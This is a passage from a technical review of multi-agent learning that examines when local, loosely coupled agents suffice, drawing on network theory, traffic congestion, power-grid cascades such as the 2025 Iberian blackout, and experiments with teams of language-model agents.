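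The split between individual and pair terms is also arbitrary. Suppose each agent's own term is 1 for action 0 and 0 for action 1, and the pair term is 1 for (0, 0), −2 for a mismatch and 2 for (1, 1). The totals are the same as before, but agents that each maximize their own term now choose the best joint action. The original example therefore shows that agents shouldn't ignore pair terms, but it doesn't show that separate policies can't carry out the best joint action.

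Another of the paper's arguments has a similar weakness. In its example, exactly two of five drones must climb, and Gupta and colleagues calculate that independent drones succeed at most 34.56% of the time. That limit assumes that every drone climbs with the same probability. If two particular drones always climb and the other three never do, the team succeeds every time.

Separate choices fail when the right action depends on what others have seen. In the paper's main test, each of six agents receives a random number, and only the two with the highest numbers should act. An agent that knows only its own number can't be sure whether it should act. If each agent acts only when its number is above 2/3, the group succeeds 32.9% of the time.

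Gupta and colleagues' method builds a network with a node for every action of every agent. Before the agents act, the nodes exchange information, including what each agent has observed. Agents using the method succeeded 95.7% of the time, compared with 23% to 45% for the other methods. When agents were also penalized for acting at the same time as an agent with a similar number, those using this method still succeeded about 96% of the time, while success rates for the other methods fell. The method also had the highest final return on every task in a standard set of six simulated tasks, such as pushing an object together.

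The main comparison is uneven because these agents can use all six numbers and most of the others can't. An agent that knows every number only has to check whether its own is in the top two. When Gupta and colleagues removed the links between agents, performance fell to the level of the other methods, but removing the links also removed the shared observations. A fairer control would give ordinary agents all six numbers without the network of actions. The best of the other methods, at 45%, also lets agents exchange messages before they act, which may explain how it exceeded 32.9%.

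The sharing requires many connections in large systems because every node can exchange information with every other. With two actions per agent, six agents need 144 connections and 100 agents need 40,000.

Agents can also coordinate by choosing in turn. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that if agents can take the actions of certain others into account, policies that no agent can improve alone are globally optimal. In the two-agent game, agent 2 would see agent 1's choice and match it, so agent 1 would learn that a earns 2 and b earns 1. The paper's proof that learning reaches such a policy assumes that the value splits exactly over a coordination graph under every policy, which is rare for long-run values. Agents also have to wait for one another, which may take too long if many must choose in sequence.

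## Where locality fails: shortcuts, shared resources, congestion and blackouts

Most of the evidence so far comes from rows and grids of agents in small simulations. Real roads and power grids also have shortcuts, common prices and equipment that shuts down under stress. Each of these can invalidate a different step in the argument for separate learners, even if every agent has only two or three links.

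### Shortcuts and hubs

In a ring of 1,000 agents, each linked to the one on either side, the farthest pairs are 500 hops apart. Suppose a designer adds one hub, such as a control centre, linked to every twentieth agent. Each agent in the ring now has at most three links, but any two are at most 22 hops apart. The table shows the number of agents in the neighbourhood of an agent linked to the hub.

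| κ | Ring | Ring with hub |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 55 |
| 5 | 11 | 355 |
| 12 | 25 | 1,001 |

A few random shortcuts have much the same effect as a hub. Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz drew attention to this in 1998, and researchers call networks with such shortcuts small worlds. Simon's telephone wires are an example of these shortcuts.

The decay results still hold when distance is measured in hops. But with 20 state-action pairs per agent, a table covering just the 2-hop neighbourhood would need more than 10⁷¹ entries. Having few links and effects that fade with distance therefore doesn't guarantee a small local model.

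A designer may still be able to keep the model small by treating the hub as an influence source. Each agent then needs to forecast one extra variable instead of the states of the 49 other agents on the far side of the hub. This forecast is easy to make if the hub follows a timetable, but hard if the hub reacts to every agent.

### Links that come and go at random

In many networks the shortcuts aren't fixed. On most days a person could catch a disease from a neighbour, but only once a year from a stranger across town. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Networked Systems* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies agents on a fixed map where a random set of links is active at each step. An agent's next state depends only on itself and the agents that have an active link to it at that step.

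Let X be the number of steps before a chain of active links first brings an effect from outside an agent's κ-hop neighbourhood. With rewards between 0 and 1, Lin and colleagues prove that

difference in Q ≤ average of γˣ / (1 − γ)

In a fixed network, an outside effect has to cross every hop, so the number of steps it takes to arrive, X, can't be small. With random links X is occasionally small, and those cases can dominate the average of γˣ. Suppose γ = 0.9, and an outside effect arrives after one step with probability 0.01 and after 50 steps otherwise. The average of γˣ is about 0.014, and the one-step case contributes 0.009 of that.

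How fast the bound shrinks as κ grows depends on how often long links occur.

- If links never exceed some fixed length, decay is still exponential but slower. When no link spans five hops or more and agents use only their own states, the rate for γ = 0.9 becomes 0.9^(1/5), or about 0.98 per hop.
- If the frequency of links falls exponentially with their length, decay is nearly exponential. The bound is a constant times ρ^(κ/(1 + ln(κ + 1))). With ρ = 0.5, it takes about 30 hops to fall to 1% of the constant, compared with 7 for ordinary exponential decay. This result also requires that the number of agents at each distance grow no faster than a power of the distance, as it does on a street grid.
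- If the frequency falls only as a power of the length, as in common models of social networks, the bound can't shrink faster than a power of κ. Lin and colleagues conjecture that it does shrink that fast.

The conjecture can't hold for every power. The table shows the average number of active links between an agent on a large square grid and agents more than κ hops away. In the last column, the grid extends 1,000 hops in every direction.

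| κ | Link probability halves with each hop | Link probability 1/distance³ | Link probability 1/distance² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 20.8 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 18.2 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 0.20 | 15.6 |

In the last column, the number of long links grows with the size of the grid. An outside effect then almost always arrives within one step, whatever κ is, and the bound hardly shrinks.

The experiments provide little evidence of how much ignoring long links hurts performance. In one, wireless users on small grids learned with κ = 1 and γ = 0.7 and beat a tuned version of the ALOHA protocol, but that system has no long links. The other simulated an epidemic among 25 agents on a 5 × 5 grid, where two agents at distance d had an active link with probability 2⁻ᵈ. Agents could give up some reward to lower their risk of infection, and they again learned with κ = 1.

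On average, an agent at the centre of that grid has 2 active links to its immediate neighbours and 3.25 to agents farther away, so its value estimates left out most of its contacts. Lin and colleagues tracked the reward during training but describe no comparison with a larger neighbourhood or another method. Their theory also assumes that the links are random and independent from one step to the next, whereas a closed bridge stays closed for days. They leave the study of persistent links to later work.

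### Budgets, prices and common shocks

Agents can depend on each other without any link between them. Suppose 1,000 car chargers share a substation that can supply 200 of them at once, and each charges 10% of the time. If they do so independently, about 100 are active at any moment, give or take 10, and the substation practically never overloads. If they instead all charge whenever electricity is cheap, which is also 10% of the time, the average is still 100, but all 1,000 charge at once and overload the substation.

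Each charger is active 10% of the time in both cases, so its own record looks the same, and no charger changes another's state. A designer who checked each local model against its own data, or looked for direct effects between pairs, would find nothing wrong.

Common shocks also undermine the argument that large pools are easier to divide than small ones. Chen and Peng's result relies on the share of agents in each state staying close to a fixed number, which happens when agents behave roughly independently. With a common price, the share of active chargers jumps between 0 and 1 no matter how many chargers there are.

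Adding the price to every agent's local model helps each charger predict its own costs. This is similar to the special role Simon gave the consumption sector. It prevents the overload only if the price also reflects the load on the substation, but then the agents affect each other through the price, which is a new problem.

Suppose each charger picks one of two hours every night, and the price in each hour is proportional to the number that choose it. If 600 chose the first hour yesterday and 400 the second, every charger in the first hour can save money by moving. If all of them move, the second hour has all 1,000 chargers and the highest possible price, so the next night they all move to the first hour. Each charger can reasonably ignore its own effect, because it changes the price by only a thousandth of the maximum, but together they never settle on the even split that would be cheapest.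 If only a tenth of the chargers in the more expensive hour moved each night, the numbers would soon stay within 40 of an even split.

Something similar can happen on a national grid. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* lists factors that interacted in the 2025 Iberian blackout, including market schedules that made plants change their output quickly.

### Traffic near capacity

The strength of a link can depend heavily on how full the system is. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and service times, the average number of cars present is u/(1 − u), where u is traffic as a share of capacity. The table shows the effect of a neighbouring junction sending 5% more cars.

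| Traffic as a share of capacity | Average number of cars | After 5% more traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 4 | 5.3 |
| 90% | 9 | 17.2 |
| 95% | 19 | 399 |

At 95% of capacity, the same percentage increase in load that hardly matters at half capacity makes the average queue 21 times as long. A designer who measured the neighbour's influence only at half capacity would therefore underestimate it.

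Congestion can also reverse the direction of influence. Suppose junctions stand in a row along a one-way avenue, and each road between them holds 20 cars. The last junction normally lets through 10 cars a minute, but roadworks reduce this to 5. If 4 cars a minute arrive, the roadworks affect nobody upstream.

If 6 cars a minute arrive and only 5 can leave, the last road gains one car a minute and is full after 20 minutes. From then on, the junction before it can release only 5 cars a minute, whatever its light does, so the next road back begins to fill. The jam moves back by one junction every 20 minutes and cuts the flow through each junction it reaches by the same one car a minute, so the effect doesn't fade with distance.

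A program that learned the interaction graph in light traffic would find links only from each junction to the next one downstream. It would have no data on the links running back upstream, which appear only when a road is full. Agents trained with this graph would lack the information they need during a jam.

Real traffic jams spread from road to road. *Scale-free resilience of real traffic jams* compares this process to falling dominoes, which can produce congestion of any size. The study includes data from the Beijing–Shenyang Highway during a busy holiday week in October 2015. Jam sizes and clearing times followed scale-free distributions, in which large values are rare but no value is typical. No neighbourhood radius would therefore separate ordinary jams from exceptional ones.

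Traffic correlations in major cities also fall slowly with distance, as a power law, according to earlier work summarized in *Beehive scale-free emergent dynamics*.

Correlations that decay slowly with distance don't by themselves show that locality fails, because common causes can also produce them. Two towns with the same working hours have jams at the same time even if no road joins them. To find out whether distant junctions affect each other, a designer would have to compare days with the same demand, or change the lights at one junction and measure traffic at the other.

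Zhao, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Spatio-temporal propagation of cascading overload failures in spatially embedded networks*, modelled how overloads spread through a network laid out in space. Failures spread outward from the initial failure at a roughly constant speed, which was lower when the parts of the network had more spare capacity. Distant agents therefore have some warning. But a late failure can still arrive at full strength, as in the row of agents that copy each other, and then only discounting reduces its weight.

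### When a power line fails

Drivers can avoid a closed road or wait, but when a power line fails, its electricity shifts at once to all the remaining routes, dividing roughly in inverse proportion to their reactance, a measure of how strongly a line resists alternating current. Suppose a power station supplies a city over three routes. The table shows the flow on each in megawatts (MW), during the day and at night, before and after the first route fails.

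| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactance | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Safe limit | 70 | 40 | 35 |
| Day, all routes working | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Day, route 1 failed | – | 66 | 44 |
| Night, all routes working | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Night, route 1 failed | – | 33 | 22 |

During the day, the line failure pushes both remaining routes over their limits, and protective equipment may soon disconnect them. At night, the same failure does no harm. The routes can run through different regions and meet only at their ends, so the next line to fail may be far from the first.

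On 4 July 2025 a broken wire disconnected a 400-kilovolt line in the Czech Republic. Generation in one part of the system then fell unexpectedly, which led to increasing overloads a couple of minutes after the line was lost, according to *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), a report by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

In *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids*, Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017) simulated cascading failures on the grid of the United States and southern Canada. They used 46 snapshots of the system from 2008 to 2013, covering different seasons and levels of demand. In each simulation they removed three lines, recalculated the flows, disconnected the next line to overheat, and repeated this until no more lines failed.

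Very few lines were vulnerable, meaning that they overheated in clearly more than one in 2,000 simulated events in a given snapshot. On average, 48 of the 7,637 lines in the Texas network and 81 of the 20,397 in the western network were vulnerable. Across the whole grid and all snapshots, only 10.8% of the links between locations ever failed from overload, and a fifth of those accounted for about 85% of such failures.

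Lines at the end of a branch almost never overheated, because no rerouted power could reach them. Lines in the well-connected core, which have many parallel routes, were at higher risk. The number of links would therefore be a poor guide to which local models are safe. Distance would also be a poor guide, because in the Texas and western networks the average distance between two vulnerable lines was comparable to the size of the whole network.

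The cascades were also partly local. In the eastern network, Yang and colleagues started each cascade within one region, and failures generally didn't spread far beyond it. Cascades that cut off at least 300 MW of supply tended to start with failures close to each other and to a vulnerable line. An agent in charge of one region might therefore do better to watch a few dozen particular lines than everything within κ hops.

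The same three researchers found in *Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades* (2017) that some lines tend to fail together, often in surprisingly large groups. A model that gave each line an independent probability of failure would underestimate the chance of losing many at once.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, overvoltage caused a complete loss of power in Spain and Portugal, even though voltage looks like the part of a power system best suited to local control. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains why it looks that way. Some of the energy in an alternating-current grid, called reactive power, flows back and forth without doing any work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. Sending much of it over a long distance requires an unacceptably large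 difference in voltage, so operators have to manage it close to the problem.

About half an hour before the collapse, power flows and voltages began to oscillate. Operators reconnected ten lines, reduced exports to France and disconnected some reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. This stopped the oscillations but raised the voltage, partly because lightly loaded lines absorb less reactive power. Voltages were still within their limits at 12:32, but less than a minute and a half later the whole system was down.

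| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and smaller ones lose 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Plants in several provinces disconnect, with 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
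| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Three local responses made the voltage rise further. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so a plant that halved its output also halved its absorption. Plants that disconnected to protect themselves from high voltage stopped absorbing reactive power altogether and left the lines more lightly loaded. Automatic systems also cut off customers because the frequency was falling. Cutting off customers normally helps when generation is short, but here it reduced absorption further, although Bialek reports that blocking these systems would not have prevented the blackout.

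In a toy example of such a chain, ten plants disconnect at 421, 422, and so on up to 430 kilovolts, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 1 kilovolt. If the voltage rises from 420 to 421, the first plant disconnects, which triggers the second, and the chain continues until all ten have disconnected. If each disconnection raised the voltage by only half a kilovolt, the chain would stop after one plant. If the voltage had started at 419, the same initial rise would not have disconnected any plants. In the full chain, each effect is small and local, but it doesn't fade, because every plant that disconnects adds a new disturbance.

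Sensible local decisions only partly explain the blackout. Disconnecting a plant at a dangerous voltage is sensible, but many plants had protection settings that didn't match the rules or the needs of the system, and some disconnected too early. Every disconnection before 12:33:18 happened while transmission voltages in Spain were still below the permitted maximum of 435 kilovolts. Several conventional power stations absorbed less than 75% of the reactive power that operators had asked for, and they faced no penalty for this.

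A rule required the plants to keep the fixed proportion whatever the local voltage. Operators with a view of the whole grid took the measures against the oscillations, under a protocol agreed between Spain and France. Central control therefore failed too, because these measures solved one problem without leaving enough margin for another.

Portugal's experience suggests that better local rules would have helped. Wind and solar plants above 1 MW help control voltage there, and Portugal had no voltage problem until the collapse spread from Spain. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls the blackout "a local issue that escalated very quickly". It recommends that plants respond to voltage where possible and that reactors switch automatically. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and operators had no time to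 connect the rest by hand.

Learning agents could contribute to a similar blackout because of poorly designed rewards as well as inaccurate models. A plant that earned money for its output and lost money only for damage to its own equipment would learn to disconnect early, even if it predicted its own voltage perfectly, because its reward would not account for the harm to everyone else.

### Redrawing the graph from observed influence

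Defenders of local methods can reply that these failures show only that designers drew the wrong graph. If losing one line regularly overloads another 300 km away, the two should count as neighbours. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (Hines, Dobson and Rezaei, 2015) tests this idea. It begins with a blackout in the western United States on 2 July 1996, in which the sequence of failures jumped hundreds of kilometres several times.

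They build the new graph from many simulated cascades, in three steps:

1. Divide each cascade into generations, with a gap of at least 30 seconds between one generation and the next.
2. For each line i, estimate λ, the average number of failures it causes in the next generation.
3. For each pair of lines, estimate g, the probability that a failure caused by line i is a failure of line j.

The strength of the link from i to j is then

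probability that j fails next = 1 − e^(−λg)

For example, if the loss of one line causes 0.6 further failures on average, and one particular line accounts for half of those, the link between the two lines has a strength of 0.26. Hines and colleagues can then multiply matrices to compute how far failures spread, as long as the largest eigenvalue is below one. This condition is similar to the spectral condition for agents.

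The study applied the method to a model of the Polish grid at its winter peak, with 2,896 lines and transformers. It simulated the loss of every possible pair, about 4.2 million in all, of which 3,170 caused at least one further failure. Cascades generated from the influence graph, which looked nothing like the physical grid, had nearly the same size distribution as the simulated ones, except that the very longest were missing.

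Hines and colleagues also used the graph to choose ten lines, doubled the limits of those lines and reran the original simulator. Cascades of 50 or more failures became 94% less likely, and the risk from large blackouts fell by about 80%. In 614 of the worst cases, the average number of further failures fell from 55.8 to 14.1. Doubling the limits of ten lines chosen by a standard ranking method reduced it only to 42.5. This is good evidence that the graph captured real influences, at least within the simulator.

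*Dynamically induced cascading failures in power grids* supports the same reply with a model based on the layout of the Spanish grid. The time at which a cascade reached each line was highly correlated with the line's "effective distance" from the first failure. Locality can therefore still hold when distance is measured in something other than kilometres.

Outside a simulator, there may be too little data to draw such a graph. Suppose each line in the Polish model fails about once a year, as Hines and colleagues assume, and stays out for an hour. If failures were independent, about 960 pairs a year would overlap. Only one pair in 1,300 starts a cascade, so collecting 3,170 cascades would take more than 4,000 years, even if the grid were always at its winter peak. Storms cause many failures at once, which would shorten the wait but also make it harder to tell whether one failure influenced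 another or both had a common cause.

Even with thousands of simulated cascades, most of the 8.4 million possible links had few or no observations, so Hines and colleagues assumed that the same links apply at every stage of a cascade. *A Markovian influence graph formed from utility line outage data* later built an influence graph from a utility's real outage records. The paper points out that historical data can't show whether a proposed improvement would work, and that simulations include only some of the ways cascades spread.

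The influence graph also changes with load. In the example with three routes, losing the first overloads the other two during the day and neither at night. A graph averaged over both would show links at half strength, which is wrong both day and night. In the simulations by Yang and colleagues, the average size of a cascade varied by a factor of ten to a hundred between conditions. Many lines were vulnerable in more than one snapshot (in Texas, 2.9 times as many as chance would predict), but few were vulnerable in all of them. A designer could draw a separate graph for each condition, but that would split already scarce data among the graphs.

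Changing the system also changes the graph. Yang and colleagues warn that strengthening the vulnerable lines could make others vulnerable. Learning agents create the same problem whenever they alter the flows, so a graph inferred under their old policies may not fit their new ones.

Past data can't reveal a kind of influence that has never occurred. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the Iberian collapse was the first in continental Europe to involve a cascade of generators disconnecting as voltage rose. A graph inferred from earlier blackouts there would have lacked the links that represent this cascade. Engineers could have added some of those links using physics and the plants' protection settings, but only if they had known those settings. Grid operators could not observe many of the small solar installations that disconnected.

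## Dividing tasks among language-model agents

Many AI systems now consist of several language-model agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching the web or running code, and reads the results. A team of agents can divide a task. Whether this works better than using a single agent depends partly on the task's decomposability, meaning how far agents can do the subtasks without each other's results. Length can matter too, because dividing a long task can help even if the task is sequential.

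Decomposability differs from sparse interaction, which concerns how often agents affect each other. In a relay of five agents that each continue the previous one's calculation, interaction is sparse because each agent receives a single message. But each later agent must wait for the previous result, and a mistake by the first agent reaches the last. By contrast, four agents that search separate archives through one slow search tool constantly delay each other, even though none needs another's findings.

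### Parallel and sequential tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, usually with three working agents:

- Independent: the agents work alone, and a program joins their answers without checking them.
- Centralised: a coordinator assigns the work and checks the results.
- Decentralised: the agents discuss the task over several rounds.
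- Hybrid: a coordinator directs the agents, who can also talk to each other.

The revised study covers 260 combinations of team, model and benchmark. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all since replaced by newer ones, and kept the tools and prompts the same throughout. Teams and single agents had the same total budget of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The table shows the average share of tasks solved.

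| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |

The centralised team performed 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, but every kind of team performed between 39% and 70% worse on crafting. Decentralised teams did best on web research and office tasks, with gains of 9% and 6% over a single agent.

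Judging by the logs, this may be because financial questions are easier to divide among agents than crafting tasks. For a financial question, one agent can study news and regulation while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. To craft an object, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts it. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although the lookup took one step and every agent could already see the inventory.

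Part of the loss may come from the fixed token budget. Averaged over all benchmarks, a single agent took 7 turns and a centralised team took 28. Each had 4,800 tokens in total, or about 670 per turn for the single agent and 170 for the team. A team with a larger budget might lose less.

Kim and colleagues also estimated how errors spread. Their "error amplification" factor is an estimate, based on the tokens in the logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It is 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised ones. Independent teams did not make 17 times as many mistakes. Across all benchmarks, they failed 63% of tasks, compared with 54% for centralised teams and 53% for single agents. Independent agents exchange no messages, so they can't mislead each other, but nobody catches their errors before they enter the combined answer. A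 coordinator can catch some of them. Agents overlooked earlier information in 8% of cases under a coordinator and 24% in independent teams. However, once the analysis accounted for other differences between teams, the amplification factor had no significant effect of its own on success.

Decomposability is a plausible explanation for the gap between finance and crafting, but the study doesn't test it as a prediction. Kim and colleagues gave each benchmark a complexity score, and finance and crafting scored almost the same, at 0.41 and 0.42. They pointed to decomposability as the difference after seeing the results. The score also depends partly on how much teams had lost on each benchmark.

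Another possible explanation is that single agents left teams more room to improve in finance than in crafting. The finding that held up best in the study's own statistical checks is that teams add little once a single agent solves more than about 45% of tasks, and single agents were below that level in finance and above it in crafting. Room for improvement can't fully explain the results, because single agents also did poorly on web research and command-line tasks, where teams gained little or did worse. With only six benchmarks, the two explanations are hard to separate.

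A regression based on these results correctly predicted the best of the five arrangements in 87% of the cases Kim and colleagues held out, but those cases came from the same six benchmarks. For each of three newer models on web research, it predicted that the hybrid team would do best, but another kind of team did better.

### When a handoff is worth its cost

Language models often become less reliable as their context, the text they take into account, gets longer. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, built a model in which dividing a task keeps contexts short, but each handoff between agents loses information.

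A task has L steps, all of which must succeed. A step that fails with probability ε has loss g = −ln(1 − ε), which is close to ε when failures are rare. Losses add up over the steps, and a task with total loss G succeeds with probability e^(−G).

The task description has c₀ tokens and each step adds k more, so a single agent has a context of c₀ + kt at step t. Now let a new agent take over at every step, with a note of s tokens from the previous one. Its context is always c₀ + s + k, but each handoff adds a loss h for whatever the note leaves out or gets wrong. If loss rises in a straight line with context, g = g₀ + λc, then the single agent's extra loss at step t is

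λ × (k(t − 1) − s)

Adding this up from step 2 to step L and subtracting L − 1 handoffs gives

advantage of the team = (L − 1) × (½λkL − λs − h)

The team therefore does better when

L > 2(h + λs)/(λk)

If context length makes no difference, λ is zero and the team never does better than a single agent. Anchan and Sen argue that theorems in favour of single agents depend on this assumption.

Their example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step, with c₀ = 1,000, k = 400, s = 300, g₀ = 0.002, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02. The threshold is 2 × 0.0215/0.002 = 21.5, so a team that hands off after every transaction does better than a single agent when there are 22 or more transactions. Handing off less often improves the team's chances further. For long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/(λk)), which is 4.5 here. The table gives the resulting chances of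 success.

| Transactions | Single agent | New agent every transaction | New agent every five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |

Anchan and Sen then tested their predictions on computer-generated ledgers with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. Some entries cancelled or released an entry three to twelve steps earlier, identified only by a code. Each agent in the team handled five transactions and wrote a note for the next agent. The single agent's failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7% with less than 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with more than 36,000. From this curve and a separate measurement of the handoff loss, they predicted that dividing the task would help from 10 transactions on.

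The table shows how often a system got every transaction in a ledger right, based on 100 ledgers of each length. It leaves out percentage fees because one wrong balance makes all later fees wrong. A ledger counts as correct only if each note also passes on the correct balance.

| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Team, predicted | Team, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
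| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The team also reached the correct final balance more often, by 64% to 49% for 20 transactions and 10% to 0% for 100.

These results support the model, but they don't test the crossover, because the shortest ledger was twice as long as the predicted threshold. Anchan and Sen also settled the details of their analysis after all the runs were complete. The estimated handoff loss was 0.036, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18, so it may have been close to zero. The task made handoffs easy, because the notes were supposed to list the last twelve transactions and all open holds, which covers everything a later entry could refer to. The next agent didn't need the rest of the history, just as the rover only has to remember whether and when a plan arrived.

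Division helped in the ledger task even though the task is sequential, with each balance depending on the one before. It hurt in crafting, where a task takes only a few steps and there is little context to save. The benefit of division doesn't require several agents. In Anchan and Sen's model, a single agent that periodically clears its context and continues from its own notes counts as a divided system.

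Phone control is another largely sequential task in which division helped. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) split the work by role, with separate agents to plan, track progress, read the screen, decide and carry out actions. An early version of the system completed 79% of 90 Android tasks. Giving all the roles to one agent, with nearly everything else unchanged, lowered the success rate by 26 percentage points. The full system took a median of 281 seconds per task, compared with 137 for a simple single agent.

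They designed the roles partly to give each agent a shorter, more focused context, but it isn't clear that this explains the gain. Of the 105 failures of the simple agent that they classified, only 12 involved managing context, and nearly a third were errors in reading the screen or finding the right element on it.

### Changing the organisation but not the protocol

A team's organisation (who has which role) is hard to compare across systems that also combine answers in different ways. Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, separated the two by keeping the protocol for combining answers fixed and changing only which agent was accountable for the result.

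Who is accountable has no effect under the voting and debate protocols, so any differences in score had to be due to chance. In single runs, these differences reached 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the whole organisation shifted scores on maths problems by up to 0.20, which the paper presents as evidence that organisation matters, but this shift is barely larger than the chance differences. Each score came from only ten questions.

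In another protocol, Blender, the accountable agent writes the final answer, so moving accountability from the "chair" to the "critic" changed the writer from GLM-5.2 to DeepSeek. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, the average score rose from 0.34 to 0.48, and it rose in all three repeats. But each model scored at least 0.50 when it answered alone.

Chen and colleagues conjectured that the final answer should come from whichever model does better alone. This held on one of three datasets in the first repeat, all three in the second and one in the third. Every variant had a perfect score on one dataset, so only the other two could show a difference between the models. They kept a narrower claim that accountability matters when it determines which model writes the answer, and that designers have to find the best choice by testing.

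Other evidence on where to put the stronger model is mixed. In Favreau and colleagues' system, a small model could fill every role except the one that decides what to do. Using it in that role cut success to 10%. In Kim and colleagues' web research tests, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong coordinator in all three model families, but only by 2 to 5 points.

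### Sparse communication

More messages don't necessarily improve a team's performance. In Kim and colleagues' study, hybrid teams averaged 44 turns and solved 45% of tasks, while centralised teams averaged 28 turns and solved 46%. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which sparse links between agents reduced computation while preserving or improving reasoning.

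The links a team can drop depend on the task. In *DyTopo* (2026), each agent describes what it needs and what it can offer in every round, and the program links agents whose descriptions match. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead measures each link's contribution by blocking it and running the team again. The resulting smaller networks gave a better balance of performance and communication overhead on six benchmarks. But blocking one link at a time can mislead, because if two agents send the same fact to a third, blocking either message alone changes nothing even though the team may need one of them to answer correctly.

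Communication also limits the useful size of a team. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams that built web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents, although total token use kept rising as teams grew.

### Teams that learn

Most of these experiments use models that are already trained. Kim and colleagues, for example, kept all model weights fixed. Such studies can show how to divide work among agents with fixed abilities, but not how well the agents would learn together. During joint training, handoffs could become more efficient as one agent learned to write what the next one needs. The two agents could also settle on a poor convention that neither can improve alone, as in the two-agent game.

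Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, derive upper bounds on the number of training examples that a team or a single agent needs to get within ε of the best achievable reward. Suppose K agents each write one part of an answer and together have as many trainable parameters as the single agent. If the reward for each part doesn't depend on the other parts, the team's bound is about 1/K of the single agent's. If it depends on the earlier parts, the team's bound is about K² times the single agent's, because early errors can carry over. With four agents, the team's bound is about a quarter of the single agent's in the first case and about 16 times as large in the second. Because these are only upper bounds, the comparison doesn't prove that a team with dependent parts learns more slowly.

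A designer can also train the agents as if their parts were independent when they aren't. If this changes the reward by at most α, the number of examples grows by a factor of roughly

1/(1 − 2α/ε)²

and the guarantee disappears once α reaches half of ε. With four equal agents, the fourfold saving outweighs this factor as long as α is below a quarter of ε.

Su and Wu tested the theory on school maths problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. A team of agents learned from fewer examples than a single agent when the task combined several unrelated problems. The single agent did better when the task was one problem split into thinking and solving. These results match the theory, but the two tasks differ in more than whether their parts depend on each other.

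How designers train a team can matter as well as how they divide the task. *ProST* (2025) trains teams of small language models by introducing subtasks progressively. On tasks the teams completed, this led to fewer errors in most subtasks than standard training did.

*Agent Q-Mix* (2026) is closer to the multi-agent learning in the rest of this field. Its agents learn whom to communicate with through QMIX, which combines their separate values into a team value that never falls when one of them rises. The agents therefore maximize the learned team value when each picks its own best action. But if two agents know the same fact and only one needs to send it, one message raises the true team value and a second lowers it, as in the repair game. QMIX can't represent such a value exactly.

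Agent Q-Mix learns which links to use between language models but does not train the models themselves. A direct test of sparse interaction in learning still seems to be missing. It would train the models once with few links and once with many, then compare the results and the amount of training required.
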